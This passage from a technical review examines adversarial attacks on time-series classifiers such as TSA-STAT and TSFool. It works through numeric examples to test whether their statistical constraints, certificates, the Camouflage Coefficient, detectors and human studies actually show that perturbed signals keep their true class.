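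Real movements are less symmetrical. The classes in the HAPT dataset (Reyes-Ortiz, Anguita and colleagues, 2015) include several opposite pairs, such as stand-to-sit and sit-to-stand, and stand-to-lie and lie-to-stand, according to its description on OpenML, a site for sharing datasets. A phone at the waist records acceleration and rotation. If someone stood up by exactly retracing the movement of sitting down, both sets of readings would appear in reverse order, and the rotation readings would also change sign. The statistics of the acceleration channels would then match. The mean rotation might still separate some pairs. Someone who lies down turns through about 90 degrees, which averages about 22 degrees per second over a four-second recording, and getting up gives a similar figure in the other direction. But when someone sits down or stands up, the trunk leans forward and then straightens,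 so the mean rotation is close to zero for both. People do not retrace their movements exactly, so the other statistics may differ somewhat, but Belkhouja and Doppa did not choose them in a way that ensures they differ by more than εᵢ.

TSA-STAT computes its statistics one channel at a time, so they also don't measure how channels relate to each other. Suppose a sensor tracks a hand moving anticlockwise in a circle, with horizontal positions (1, 0, −1, 0) and vertical positions (0, 1, 0, −1). Changing the vertical positions to (0, −1, 0, 1) makes the movement clockwise but leaves the statistics of both channels the same. If the two directions are different gestures, the true label has changed.

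Requiring the statistics to match can also rule out harmless changes, such as the differences in height and camera zoom in GunPoint. A small εᵢ is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the label.

### Do polynomials reach more signals?

Belkhouja and Doppa state in their first theorem that polynomial transformations produce strictly more adversarial examples that satisfy the statistical constraints than adding a perturbation δ does. They describe this as expanding the space of "valid" examples.

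For a single signal, the claim is false if δ can be any table of numbers of the same size as X. An attacker can turn X into any other signal Y by adding δ = Y − X. Addition can therefore reach every signal, and so can a polynomial, because its first coefficient, a₀, is also a table of freely chosen numbers.

The proof reaches a different answer because it assumes that δ is a constant that cannot depend on X. This assumption makes sense for a universal attack, in which the attacker fixes one transformation in advance and applies it to many signals. The polynomial 3 − X turns (0, 1, 2, 3) into (3, 2, 1, 0) and vice versa. No single δ can do both, because the first change requires adding (3, 1, −1, −3) and the second requires subtracting it. Belkhouja and Doppa's experiments with universal attacks on WISDM fit this reading. Polynomials of degree 1 or more fooled the classifiers more often than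 a fixed perturbation did, though going beyond degree 2 brought little further gain.

Even for universal attacks, the theorem concerns only how many signals an attack can reach. It assumes that a signal with matching statistics is valid, which is what needs to be shown. As with DTW-AR, a larger search region may contain more signals that have changed class.

### What the certificate guarantees

The TSA-STAT paper also offers a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that a classifier's prediction will not change. For a given signal X, an algorithm computes a limit δ on the change in the mean (δ is not a perturbation here). Belkhouja and Doppa state that the classifier must give the same prediction for every signal whose mean differs from X's by at most δ in each channel.

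This cannot be literally true of any useful classifier on z-normalised data. Every signal has a mean of zero, so if δ were positive for even one of them, the classifier would have to give them all the same label. But Belkhouja and Doppa report at least 90% accuracy on Synthetic Control, which has six classes.

The derivation supports a much narrower statement. It extends a method from *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018), which adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most frequent label. Suppose 90% of the noisy copies of a signal are labelled walking and 10% running. Changing the signal slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies slightly, so the old and new distributions overlap heavily. If they overlap enough, walking must remain the most frequent label. Li and colleagues measure the overlap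 with the Rényi divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. They use it to guarantee that the most frequent label stays the same for every change up to a certain l2 length.

Belkhouja and Doppa apply the same reasoning to noise with a mean of zero and noise with a mean of μ_P, a fixed offset for each channel. The comparison can show that adding this offset does not change the classifier's most frequent prediction over noisy copies of a signal, which may differ from its prediction for the signal itself. It does not show whether the many other signals with the same mean as the offset signal, including all its reorderings, keep that most frequent prediction.

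The published formula has another error, which makes the bound too large when the noise is small. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, the Rényi divergence of order α between the two distributions is (α/2) μ_Pᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_P (*Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification*, 2025). Belkhouja and Doppa use Σ instead of its inverse, so with one channel their formula multiplies by the noise variance when it should divide by it.

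Suppose each noisy copy of a univariate signal receives one random offset with a variance of 0.1, and the votes split 90% to 10%. The correct formula guarantees that the vote's result stays the same for constant lifts of up to about 0.33. The published formula gives a limit of about 3.3, which is more than three standard deviations on z-normalised data. If the noise is instead independent at each time step, the correct limit falls to about 0.025 for a signal with 166 steps, because a constant lift then shifts the noisy copies along 166 independent dimensions instead of one.

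The error also affects how to interpret Belkhouja and Doppa's finding that their certified bounds shrank as they increased the noise. Their formula shrinks the bound as the variance grows even if the votes stay the same, so this finding alone doesn't support their conclusion that the classifiers were unstable under strong noise. In Li and colleagues' formula, more noise enlarges the bound for a given set of votes, although it usually also makes the votes less decisive. Li and colleagues also allow for the uncertainty of estimating vote shares from a limited number of noisy copies, whereas the TSA-STAT algorithm uses the observed shares directly.

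A second result is meant to extend the certificate from the mean to skewness, kurtosis and the root mean square. The argument for kurtosis relies on the claim that, with the measurements held fixed, the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations only rises or only falls as the mean increases. This is false for the measurements (0, 1, 2, 3), where the sum falls from 18 at a mean of 1 to 10.25 at 1.5, then rises to 18 at 2. The mean also cannot change while the measurements stay fixed. Adding a constant to every measurement does not change the skewness or kurtosis, so a bound on that constant gives no bound on either.

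Even a corrected certificate would guarantee only that the prediction stays the same. In the insect dataset, an offset can turn a signal of one class into a signal of another, so a guarantee that covered this offset could certify a wrong prediction, as the DTW guarantee can. Li and colleagues write that any perturbed input within their bound "can be classified correctly", but this follows only if the original classification was correct and the true label has not changed.

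### Evidence from plots and from other classifiers

Belkhouja and Doppa compared TSA-STAT with projected gradient descent using t-SNE, a plotting method similar in purpose to multidimensional scaling. For the HAPT and WISDM datasets, they plotted signals from one class together with the adversarial versions from each attack. The TSA-STAT versions lay at least as close to the original signals as the projected gradient descent versions did.

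This is some evidence that the attack did not reverse or scramble those signals. If the plots used Euclidean distance, the usual choice for t-SNE, a reversed signal would probably have landed far from its original. But the plots contain no signals from any other class, so they would look the same if a perturbed stand-to-sit recording were near its original but even nearer to a group of sit-to-stand recordings. The plots are therefore evidence that the perturbed signals resemble their originals, but only indirect evidence for the paper's conclusion that TSA-STAT gives "better true-label guarantees". Belkhouja and Doppa also base that conclusion on the accuracy of classifiers trained on the perturbed signals, which is indirect evidence too.

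They also tested whether examples made for one classifier work on others. They designed the attacks against a convolutional network and applied them to two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, which process a signal step by step. The table gives the share of signals that each recurrent network also assigned to the attacker's target class.

| Dataset | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinder-Bell-Funnel | 89% | 87% |
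| Synthetic Control | 80% | 71% |
| CricketX | 58% | 56% |
| WISDM | 50% | 41% |
| Chlorine Concentration | 39% | 49% |
| HAPT | 37% | 43% |
| Character Trajectories | 5.7% | 5.5% |

Belkhouja and Doppa take the high transfer figures as a sign of a strong attack, but the figures would also be high if the attack had changed the true class. If an altered bell has become a funnel, any accurate classifier should classify it as a funnel. The two datasets with the highest figures are the simulated ones, in which some classes are reversals of others. This pattern doesn't prove that the classes changed, since different networks often share the same weaknesses and simulated classes may be easier to attack. But because a changed class would also produce successful transfer, such transfer cannot count as evidence that the altered series kept their true labels.

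For Cylinder-Bell-Funnel, an experimenter could directly count how many perturbed signals keep their labels. The dataset's formulas specify the probability of every possible signal under each of the three classes, so the experimenter could calculate which class is most probable for each perturbed signal. This calculation is the ideal classifier, which real datasets lack. Because the noise is Gaussian, it works even for distorted signals that the simulation would almost never produce. The calculation would have to account for the archive's normalisation.

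### Adding features that depend on order

Statistics that depend on order would detect some of these changes, but the most familiar ones miss the reversal. The signals in the next table contain the same four values, so TSA-STAT's statistics are identical for all of them. The autocorrelation compares each measurement with the next. The difference between halves is the mean of the last two measurements minus the mean of the first two. A shapelet is a short pattern typical of a class, here the rising step (0, 1). Its distance from a signal is the smallest Euclidean distance between the pattern and any stretch of the signal of the same length.

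| Signal | Autocorrelation | Difference between halves | Distance from shapelet (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2, 3) | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 2, 1, 0) | 0.25 | −2 | 1.41 |
| (0, 2, 1, 3) | −0.35 | 1 | 1.00 |
| (1, 3, 0, 2) | −0.75 | −1 | 1.00 |

Autocorrelation distinguishes the smooth signals from the scrambled ones but gives the same value for rising and falling. Even if it had passed the selection test, TSA-STAT would still have accepted the reversal. The power spectrum has the same limitation because it measures how strongly a signal oscillates at each frequency, which reversing the signal does not change. Both features would help with other classes. For example, a cyclic chart in Synthetic Control has a strong peak in its spectrum that a normal chart lacks, and this is one of the pairs that Euclidean distance confuses.

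Comparing the two halves separates rising from falling. An experimenter can also divide the signal into more segments and constrain the mean of each, which leaves the attacker less freedom to rearrange the signal. When each segment is a single time step, the constraint becomes an ordinary l-infinity limit, and a peak that arrives one step late again counts as a large change. The number of segments therefore sets how much movement in time the constraint allows, much as the window does for DTW, and the right number depends on how far a signal can shift in time without changing class.

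Shapelets, on which a later attack is also based, preserve local detail without fixing its position. In GunPoint, an experimenter could require a perturbed gun trace to keep the small bump made by drawing the gun and not to contain the dip that marks pointing. This suits classes with a distinctive pattern that may occur at any time. It would not suit the artificial dataset in which the class depends on whether a plateau comes early or late, because the distance from a shapelet does not depend on where the match occurs.

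A better procedure would be to choose features for each dataset by how well they separate its classes, as Fulcher and Jones do. The experimenter could then set each εᵢ well below the gap between classes on that feature and check that the finished signals stay within these limits. This would have excluded the mean and standard deviation for z-normalised data and included some measure of direction for Synthetic Control. It still wouldn't guarantee that signals keep their class, because features that separate recorded signals may fail on signals designed by an attacker. A set of features that determined the class of every possible signal would be a perfect classifier, so the difficulty that Tramèr and colleagues proved for distances also applies to statistics.

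## Can a signal's position among the classes be measured?

The DTW and summary-statistic attacks mainly compare a perturbed signal with its original. Closeness to the original is weak evidence about the class, because some originals lie near the edge of their class and others deep inside it. In the machine example, where a peak of 1.0 or more means a fault, raising a peak from 0.98 to 1.02 changes the true label, but a change ten times larger, from 0.5 to 0.9, does not. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed judging a perturbed signal by where it lies among all the signals of each class. Their measure, the Camouflage Coefficient, is part of TSFool, an attack on recurrent networks that they first posted in 2022 and published in 2024.

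### The Camouflage Coefficient

Let i be the signal's original class and j the class that the classifier wrongly predicts. The centre m of a class is the average of its signals at each time step, and the spread d is the average distance of those signals from the centre. The coefficient is

C(X′) = (‖X′ − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ) / (‖X′ − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ).

The numerator is the signal's distance from the centre of the original class, in units of that class's spread. The denominator is the same quantity for the wrong class. Dividing by the spread keeps members of a widely scattered class from counting as far from its centre. Wang and colleagues want the coefficient to be as small as possible, and they read a value above 1 as a sign that the signal is "semantically closer" to the wrong class.

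The four machine recordings used earlier had peaks of 0.6 and 0.8 (normal) and 1.6 and 1.9 (faulty). The normal peaks are centred at 0.7 with a spread of 0.1, and the faulty peaks are centred at 1.75 with a spread of 0.15. Suppose an attack raises the peak of a normal signal and the classifier then labels the signal faulty.

| New peak | Spreads from normal centre | Spreads from faulty centre | Coefficient | True label |
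|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 0.35 | normal |
| 1.05 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 0.75 | faulty |
| 1.20 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 1.36 | faulty |

The coefficient is correct for the first and last signals but wrong for the second. It reaches 1 at a peak of 1.12, while the true boundary is at a peak of 1.0. The centres and spreads come from the recorded signals, which leave a wide gap, and the true boundary could lie anywhere in it.

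The coefficient also can't be used to tell whether a signal belongs to neither class. When a signal is very far from both centres, its distances to them are almost equal, so the coefficient approaches dⱼ/dᵢ. If an attack distorts a faulty signal so much that it resembles neither class, and the classifier labels it normal, the coefficient is about 0.1/0.15 = 0.67, which would count as a good result. With three or more classes, the perturbed signal may be closest to a class that the formula leaves out.

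### Misclassified signals as guides

TSFool starts from errors that the classifier already makes. Suppose a recording labelled walking lies among other walking recordings, but the network classifies it as running. TSFool uses this recording as a guide. It takes the closest walking recording that the network classifies correctly and moves it in a straight line towards the guide, stopping just before the prediction would change. It then adds a little random noise at some time steps to push the signal over the network's boundary.

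Wang and colleagues find the guides by building a simplified copy of the network, called a weighted finite automaton, which groups inputs by their raw values. If the copy labels a signal correctly but the network does not, the signal is likely to look like its own class, so they use it as a guide.

The adversarial signal lies between two recordings that both carry the original label. This is better evidence that the signal keeps that label than a small norm alone, but it depends on two assumptions. The guide's label has to be right, since a mislabelled recording also looks like a network error. The signals between the two recordings also have to belong to the class, which may not be true if the class contains signals of several shapes.

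### Results on ten datasets

Wang and colleagues attacked LSTM networks on ten UCR datasets with TSFool and nine other methods. The table shows six of the ten. The size of the change is a percentage of the dataset's range of values.

| Attack | Size of the change | Average coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 37.1% | 1.08 |
| DeepFool | 21.5% | 1.01 |
| Projected gradient descent | 22.7% | 0.99 |
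| Transfer attack | 7.7% | 1.20 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.0% | 0.88 |
| TSFool | 4.6% | 0.81 |

DeepFool pushes a signal across the nearest boundary between predictions. Boundary Attack searches along that boundary using only the classifier's predictions. The transfer attack reuses signals that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues made to fool a ResNet.

TSFool's lead depends on how the datasets are averaged. Its published figure matches an average that leaves out its highest and lowest datasets. With all ten datasets included, TSFool averages 0.875 and Boundary Attack 0.865. TSFool's highest average is 1.60 on DPOAG, a dataset of finger-bone outlines, and it averages 1.13 on PPOC, another set of bone outlines. By Wang and colleagues' own reading, the typical result on these two datasets is a failure.

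The choice of starting signals also affects the average. When Wang and colleagues ran the other attacks only on the signals TSFool had selected, the average fell from 1.08 to 0.90 for the fast gradient sign method and from 0.99 to 0.87 for projected gradient descent. Much of TSFool's advantage over these attacks therefore came from its choice of signals.

An extended version of TSFool attacks every test signal by moving it towards the nearest guide. Averaged over all ten datasets, its changes were about twice as large as those of the standard version (10.7% against 5.5%), but its coefficient was lower (0.78 against 0.875). On DPOAG the coefficient fell from 1.60 to 0.85. The signals were further from their originals but better placed within their classes, and under a norm bound the larger changes would have counted as a worse result.

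Wang and colleagues also measured the DTW distance between each perturbed signal and its original on one dataset, ECG200. It averaged 0.64 for TSFool and 1.17 for projected gradient descent. DTW distance is another measure of closeness to the original, and by the ordinary measure TSFool's changes on ECG200 were already about half as large (4.4% against 9.2%). The DTW figures therefore add little evidence about the true labels, especially since unlimited DTW is poorly suited to ECG200.

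### Averages and baselines

An average above 1 does not show that most signals moved closer to the wrong class, although Wang and colleagues concluded this from the averages for those attacks. If nine signals score 0.9 and one scores 3, the average is 1.11, but only one signal is closer to the wrong class. The average can also be below 1 when most signals are closer to the wrong class, as when six score 1.1 and four score 0.5, which gives 0.86. Averaging ratios also pulls the result upwards. A signal at 0.5 is closer to the true class by the same factor as a signal at 2 is closer to the wrong one, yet their average is 1.25. The share of signals above 1 would show directly whether most had moved closer to the wrong class.

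That share still needs a baseline, because a signal can score above 1 before anyone alters it. This is easy to calculate for a simulated dataset in *CEPAE* (2026), a paper on generating alternative versions of time series. Each series has 30 steps, starts at 0 and follows a straight line with a slope between −0.1 and 0.1 per step. In one of the two classes, an event also makes the series drop by 0.7 at step 20.

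An ordinary unaltered series with no event can be closer to the centre of the event class than to the centre of its own. For example, if the drop lasts to the end and there is no noise, a series with a slope of −0.05 is about 4.6 from the centre of its own class, where the slopes average out to zero. It is only about 3.0 from the centre of the event class, because its steady decline resembles the drop. The two classes have the same spread, so the coefficient is about 1.5.

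Real datasets have the same problem. *Uncertainty-DTW for Time Series and Sequences* reports that a classifier that picks the class with the nearest centre by Euclidean distance is right 61.3% of the time on average across the UCR archive. On average, then, 38.7% of unaltered signals are closer to the centre of a wrong class than to the centre of their own. The classifier does not divide distances by the spread, so this figure is only a rough guide to how often the coefficient would exceed 1.

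Wang and colleagues report no coefficients for unaltered signals, but their transfer attack provides a close substitute. On ECG200, the attack's success rate is 27%, and the network's error rate before any attack was 26%. On CBF (Cylinder-Bell-Funnel), the two figures are 25.8% and 24.9%. The published success rates appear to count every wrong prediction, including errors the network made before the attack. The reused signals therefore added few errors overall, and the transfer attack's coefficients on these datasets, 1.04 and 1.01, probably describe mostly ordinary mistakes. If so, a coefficient near 1 is normal for a signal that the network gets wrong, whether or not an attack has altered it.

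An experimenter can deal with this by computing each signal's coefficient before and after the attack, using the same wrong class both times. A rise from 0.4 to 0.9 is then more worrying than a coefficient that stays at 1.1.

### A class with two shapes

A centre can misrepresent a class even when every recording and label is correct. Suppose a sensor on a door distinguishes a single knock from a double knock, and a single knock can come early or late.

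- Single knock: (4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4), with centre (2, 0, 2) and spread 2.83.
- Double knock: (2.5, 0, 2.5) and (3.5, 0, 3.5), with centre (3, 0, 3) and spread 0.71.

The centre of the single-knock class is a double knock. The unaltered signal (4, 0, 0) has a coefficient of 0.22. If an attack turns it into (2, 0, 2) and the classifier predicts a double knock, the prediction is right, but the coefficient falls to 0, the best possible score. An attack that minimised the coefficient would push the signal towards this change of class.

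The extended version of TSFool could produce (2, 0, 2) if its nearest guide for an early knock were a late one, since that signal lies halfway between the two. The standard version is less likely to do this because it pairs each guide with the closest correctly classified signal.

Part of the trouble comes from averaging signals that are out of step, and aligning them first helps. *Closed-Form Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Alignment* (2022) trained a network to align signals in time before averaging them. Nearest-centre classification with these averages beat classification with plain Euclidean averages on 94% of the UCR datasets. But alignment cannot produce a sensible centre for a class whose members differ in more than timing, and, like unlimited warping, it removes information about when something happened.

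The coefficient also has the weaknesses of the distance it uses. Wang and colleagues used the l2 norm, which penalises small delays. Replacing it with DTW would introduce the valve problem instead.

### Comparing with the nearest labelled signals

An experimenter can compare the perturbed signal with its nearest recorded neighbours in each class instead of with the class centres. In the knock example, (2, 0, 2) is 0.71 from the nearest double knock and 2.83 from the nearest single knock, so this test correctly classifies it as a double knock. The test also corrects the error in the *CEPAE* example. If the dataset has 100 series without an event and their slopes are evenly spaced, one of them is within about 0.1 of the series that scored 1.5, while any series with an event is at least about 1.2 away.

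The neighbours must not include the original signal that was perturbed. It will often be the closest recorded signal, so including it would only confirm that the attack made a small change. The simplest solution is to attack signals from the test set and look for neighbours in the training set.

Researchers who study counterfactual explanations already use a version of this test. The survey *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) says such an explanation shows how a minimal change to a time series can alter a model's prediction. Adversarial examples are defined in almost the same way, but the test should place an adversarial example in its original class, whereas a counterfactual should look like a real member of the new class.

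*Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba, 2026) measures the average DTW distance from an altered signal to its 10 nearest neighbours in the new class. On the CBF dataset, this distance was 0.19 for the paper's own method, compared with 1.42 and 2.40 for two earlier methods, Glacier and M-CELS. The plots are consistent with this ranking, as the paper's method turned one shape into another, while Glacier and M-CELS made small changes that the researchers compared to adversarial attacks.

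They also used an isolation forest, which detects outliers, and it classified at least 98% of the CBF signals from all three methods as normal. This test does not show which class a signal belongs to. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) also measures plausibility by outlier scores, and it measures success by changed predictions. A signal could pass both tests without belonging to the new class.

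The CBF scores need some care because Kostrzewa and colleagues designed their method to minimise almost the same distance that they then measured, as they acknowledge. The averages also seem to include signals whose predictions never changed, and such signals would naturally be far from the new class. On GunPoint, Glacier changed no predictions and still received a score of 0.44.

An experimenter would measure an adversarial signal's distance to both classes and compare these distances with those of unaltered signals. The comparison matters because even an unaltered signal's nearest neighbour is often from another class.

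The result also depends on the number of neighbours. A single mislabelled recording can decide it when only one neighbour is used, but a rare shape may have too few examples when ten are used. If the single-knock class contains twelve early knocks and three late ones, at least seven of the ten nearest single knocks to any late knock are early. Kostrzewa and colleagues report this difficulty with classes that contain several patterns.

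### Asking other classifiers

Another check is to run the perturbed signal through classifiers that the attack did not target. If only the attacked network's prediction changes, the fault is probably in that network. If every classifier's prediction changes, the result is as ambiguous as TSA-STAT's high transfer figures, because either a change in the signal's true class or a weakness shared by the classifiers could explain it.

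Different networks often share weaknesses. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues made signals to fool a ResNet, then tested them on a second network with a different design, trained on the same data. The second network's accuracy fell by 38.2% on signals made with the fast gradient sign method and by 42.8% on those made with the basic iterative method. These drops were smaller than the ResNet's own but still large, so a majority vote between such networks would often have produced the new label.

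Baronov and colleagues explain that models trained for the same task can have similar gradients, so the same change raises the loss of both. In the earlier example with 600 measurements, changing each one by 0.1 lowered the attacked classifier's lead by 3 logits. Suppose a second classifier's weights have the same average magnitude, 0.05, and their signs match the first classifier's for 80% of the measurements. The changes to those measurements lower its lead and the changes to the other 20% raise it, for a net drop of 0.1 × 0.05 × 600 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8 logits. If only half the signs matched, the effects would cancel.

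Shared training data makes such matches more likely. Suppose that in a small gesture dataset, all the recordings of one gesture start slightly higher than the rest by chance. Any classifier trained on them may learn to rely on the starting height, and an attack that removes the difference would then fool all of them without changing the gesture. Baronov and colleagues advise attackers who need a stand-in for the target to train it on the same data and, ideally, give it a similar architecture. Someone who needs an independent check should do the reverse, for example by training a different kind of classifier on recordings of other people.

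A nearest-neighbour classifier may be a better second check on a signal's class than another neural network. Karim and colleagues found fewer adversarial signals when they attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier that used dynamic time warping (DTW) than when they attacked a neural network, and the successful attacks needed larger changes. However, a classifier that uses DTW still makes DTW's errors about timing and duration.

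TSFool's simplified copy of the network is not independent of the network either. Wang and colleagues build it from the network's internal states and outputs, so if the network misclassifies a whole type of signal, the copy may too. TSFool would then find no guides of that type.

Agreement on the original label is not conclusive either, because all the classifiers may fail to detect the change that altered the signal's class. The check is most informative when the other classifiers have already detected real changes of class, for instance in pairs of recordings that differ only in the feature that defines the class.

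### Estimating how likely each class is

A density model estimates how probable a signal is within a given class. If the estimates were accurate, multiplying each by how common its class is and choosing the class with the largest product would give the ideal classifier. Unlike the Camouflage Coefficient, a density model can represent a class whose signals take several shapes, and it can show that a signal is improbable in every class.

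One way to build such a model is a normalizing flow, a neural network that converts signals into simple random noise through reversible steps. *DiCoFlex* (2025), a method for generating counterfactual explanations, uses a flow that takes the desired class as an input. Leaving out its other inputs, the density of X′ in class y is

p(X′ | y) = p_Z(f(X′; y)) · |det J|.

Here f converts the signal into noise, p_Z is the known density of that noise, and the last factor corrects for how much f stretches or compresses the space around X′.

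For the machine, the simplest flow subtracts the class's average peak from the signal's peak and divides by the standard deviation of the class's peaks, which is 0.1 for normal signals and 0.15 for faulty ones. A perturbed peak of 1.05 becomes 3.5 under the normal class and −4.67 under the faulty class. With correction factors of 1/0.1 and 1/0.15, the densities are about 0.0087 and 0.00005. If both classes are equally common, "normal" is about 175 times as probable as "faulty" under the model, even though the machine is faulty.

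The densities show that the perturbed signal is very unusual in both classes, which the ratio does not show. An ordinary normal signal with a peak of 0.8 has a density of about 2.4, nearly 280 times the perturbed signal's. An experimenter should therefore send the perturbed signal to an expert instead of trusting the ratio.

*DiCoFlex* describes the density calculation as exact, unlike that of some other generative models. The calculation is exact for the fitted model, but that model may still describe the class poorly. GunPoint has only 50 training signals, so a flexible model would have to extrapolate to most of the space that an attacker can reach.

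Recent work on time series uses flows mainly for purposes other than checking labels. *CaPulse* (2025) uses them to detect anomalies, with each density depending on the signal's context in time. *DoFlow* (2025) computes the density of a forecast and treats a low value as a sign of an anomaly. Both can detect that something is unusual, but checking a label requires a separate density for each class. Kostrzewa and colleagues list density models as future work for handling classes that contain several patterns.

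*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a flow, a type of density model, that takes the level of agreement among a group of classifiers as an input. This favours signals on which the classifiers agree, but the flow also learns any error they share. A model trained on the recorded labels would be safer for checking adversarial signals, because the classifiers' mistakes would not enter its training data.

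## What do human judges and detectors show?

Distances, summary statistics and density models are all substitutes for someone who can look at an altered signal and name its class. Some researchers have shown altered signals to people, and others have trained programs to detect them. Depending on the study, the person or program decides whether the signal was altered, whether it resembles the original, or which class it belongs to. Only the last task directly tests whether the signal kept its true label, and few studies include it.

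### Did someone alter the signal?

Han and colleagues showed 100 pairs of ECGs to two doctors, one a specialist in the heart's electrical activity. Each pair contained an original and a version altered with projected gradient descent, which leaves small square waves that no heart produces. On average the doctors picked out the altered trace in 95% of pairs. Han and colleagues then used another 100 pairs to test their smoother attack, which averages each change with its neighbours in time. The specialist found the altered trace in 65% of them and the other doctor in 59%. Guessing on 100 pairs usually gives a score between 40% and 60%, so only the specialist clearly did better than chance.

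These scores measure how visible an attack is beside the original. Han and colleagues asked about class only for the smoothed traces, so nobody knows whether the most easily spotted traces still showed the same heart rhythm.

A detector is a program meant to recognise altered signals without access to the originals. One common type is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a signal into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. It is trained on unaltered signals, so it rebuilds those well and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Ding, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* that real signals occupy a small part of the space of possible signals, and that most attacks push a signal out of that part. On some tasks, a simple autoencoder catches about 95% of adversarial signals.

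The machine from earlier examples shows why this does not test class. Every real recording has the form (0, p, 0), and the machine is faulty when the peak p is at least 1.0. An ideal autoencoder would store only p and rebuild the other two values as zeros.

| Original | Altered signal | Rebuilt signal | Rebuilding error (l2) | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.4, 0) | (0.1, 1.4, −0.1) | (0, 1.4, 0) | 0.14 | Still faulty |
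| (0, 0.9, 0) | (0, 1.05, 0) | (0, 1.05, 0) | 0 | Changed from normal to faulty |

The two alterations are about the same size. The detector would flag the series that kept its class and pass the one whose class changed.

Ding and colleagues designed an attack that avoids detection by changing only a few time steps. On a gesture dataset, the detector caught 6.8% of the signals this attack made to fool an LSTM, compared with 90.9% for an existing attack. But changing even one time step can alter the true class. In the valve recording (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), replacing the 1 with a 0 removes the only opening.

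Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, detect attacks by turning each signal into a picture called a recurrence plot. The cell in row t and column u holds the absolute difference between the measurements at steps t and u. For the signal (0, 1, 2, 3), the first row is (0, 1, 2, 3) and the second is (1, 0, 1, 2). If an attack changes one measurement, only that step's row and column change, which leaves thin marks. Image filters can enlarge or remove these marks while barely affecting the plot of a clean signal. The detector summarises the plot in six numbers, two before filtering and two after each of two filters, and flags any signal whose numbers are unusual compared with those of clean signals.

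On the 85 datasets then in the UCR archive, this method ranked above an earlier detector against four attacks. But the signals (0, 1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1, 0) have the same recurrence plot, so an attack that turned a steady rise into a steady fall would change the class without changing any of the six numbers.

The detector may also react to harmless changes, because it learns only from clean signals and flags whatever looks different from them. For two datasets, Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar plotted clean signals, attacked signals and signals with random noise of similar strength. The noisy signals formed a group of their own, which they took as evidence that the method can tell noise from attacks. But the detector might still flag the noisy signals, since they also differ from the clean ones.

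Detectors work much better on some datasets than on others. In *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on 55 UCR datasets, where guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was 86% against the fast gradient sign method and 82% against the basic iterative method, but accuracy on ECG200 ranged from 50% to 68%. The average was 62% against their own attack, which they designed to be hard to detect.

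Wang and colleagues tested TSFool, their attack on recurrent networks, against four anomaly detectors that look for anything unusual, whatever caused it. The table gives the average share of altered signals each detector found on ten UCR datasets.

| Detector | Projected gradient descent | Carlini-Wagner | TSFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 49% | 13% | 10% |
| Isolation forest | 54% | 12% | 8% |
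| Local outlier factor | 70% | 7% | 13% |
| LSTM-based detector | 71% | 34% | 32% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that TSFool is generally the hardest of the attacks to detect. However, the detectors were unreliable, since 93% to 97% of what they flagged in the TSFool data was unaltered. An attack can also change a signal's class and still have a low detection rate, because a signal that has moved into the middle of another class is not an anomaly.

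An attack designed to look natural may even make such a move more likely. In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell altered signals from unaltered ones. They started with strong alterations and weakened them by 20% at a time until the discriminator's accuracy fell to 90% or less. Their attack is meant to fool both the classifier and the discriminator. They measured concealment as 1 minus the discriminator's F1 score, which combines the share of altered signals it detects with the share of signals it flags that are in fact altered. Across six UCR datasets and four types of network, average concealment rose from 0.24 for the standard attack to 0.88 for one version of theirs.

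Sokerin and colleagues describe the adversarial series as hard for a person to detect, but the score comes from the discriminator. The attack trains against that same discriminator, so a high score may partly reflect the discriminator's weaknesses.

On GunPoint, one of the six datasets, the attack may change a signal's true label. The discriminator is trained to accept unaltered traces of both drawing a gun and pointing as natural. Starting from a gun trace, the attack searches for a signal that the classifier labels "point" and the discriminator accepts. If both networks are accurate, the signals that best meet these conditions are genuine pointing traces. The published formula also sets no overall limit on the change. Forty steps of 0.05, the largest step size in the experiments, could move a measurement by 2, which is two standard deviations in z-normalised data.

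### Does it resemble the original?

Wang and colleagues recruited 65 volunteers aged 18 to 60 for two studies of heartbeats from ECG200. In one, the volunteers compared two altered versions of the same heartbeat, one made by TSFool and one by projected gradient descent, and chose which fitted better among recordings of the original class. Over seven such questions, TSFool received 396 votes and projected gradient descent 45, with 14 neutral. This is strong evidence that TSFool's heartbeats look more like the original class than the other attack's do. However, one version can win such a comparison even if neither still belongs to the class.

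Judgements of resemblance also depend on how the experimenter draws the signals. Chen and colleagues drew the same two series as line plots and as greyscale strips. The series had values from −1 to 1 and differed by 0.1 at a few points. These differences stood out much more in the line plots. Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which changing one pixel of a photograph by 38% is hard to notice but changing one time step of a heartbeat by the same proportion is obvious.

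The scale of the plot also matters, because stretching every signal to fill the frame hides the same information that z-normalisation removes, such as the difference between gentle and violent shaking.

Chen and colleagues cite work by Eichmann and Zgraggen (2015) and by Gogolou and colleagues (2018) in which people judged how similar line plots were. The participants' rankings agreed better with distances that compare patterns, such as DTW, than with Euclidean distance. DTW may therefore be a good model of what looks similar to people. But if viewers disregard timing and duration as DTW does, they may call a brief valve opening and a long one similar even when only the long one is a fault.

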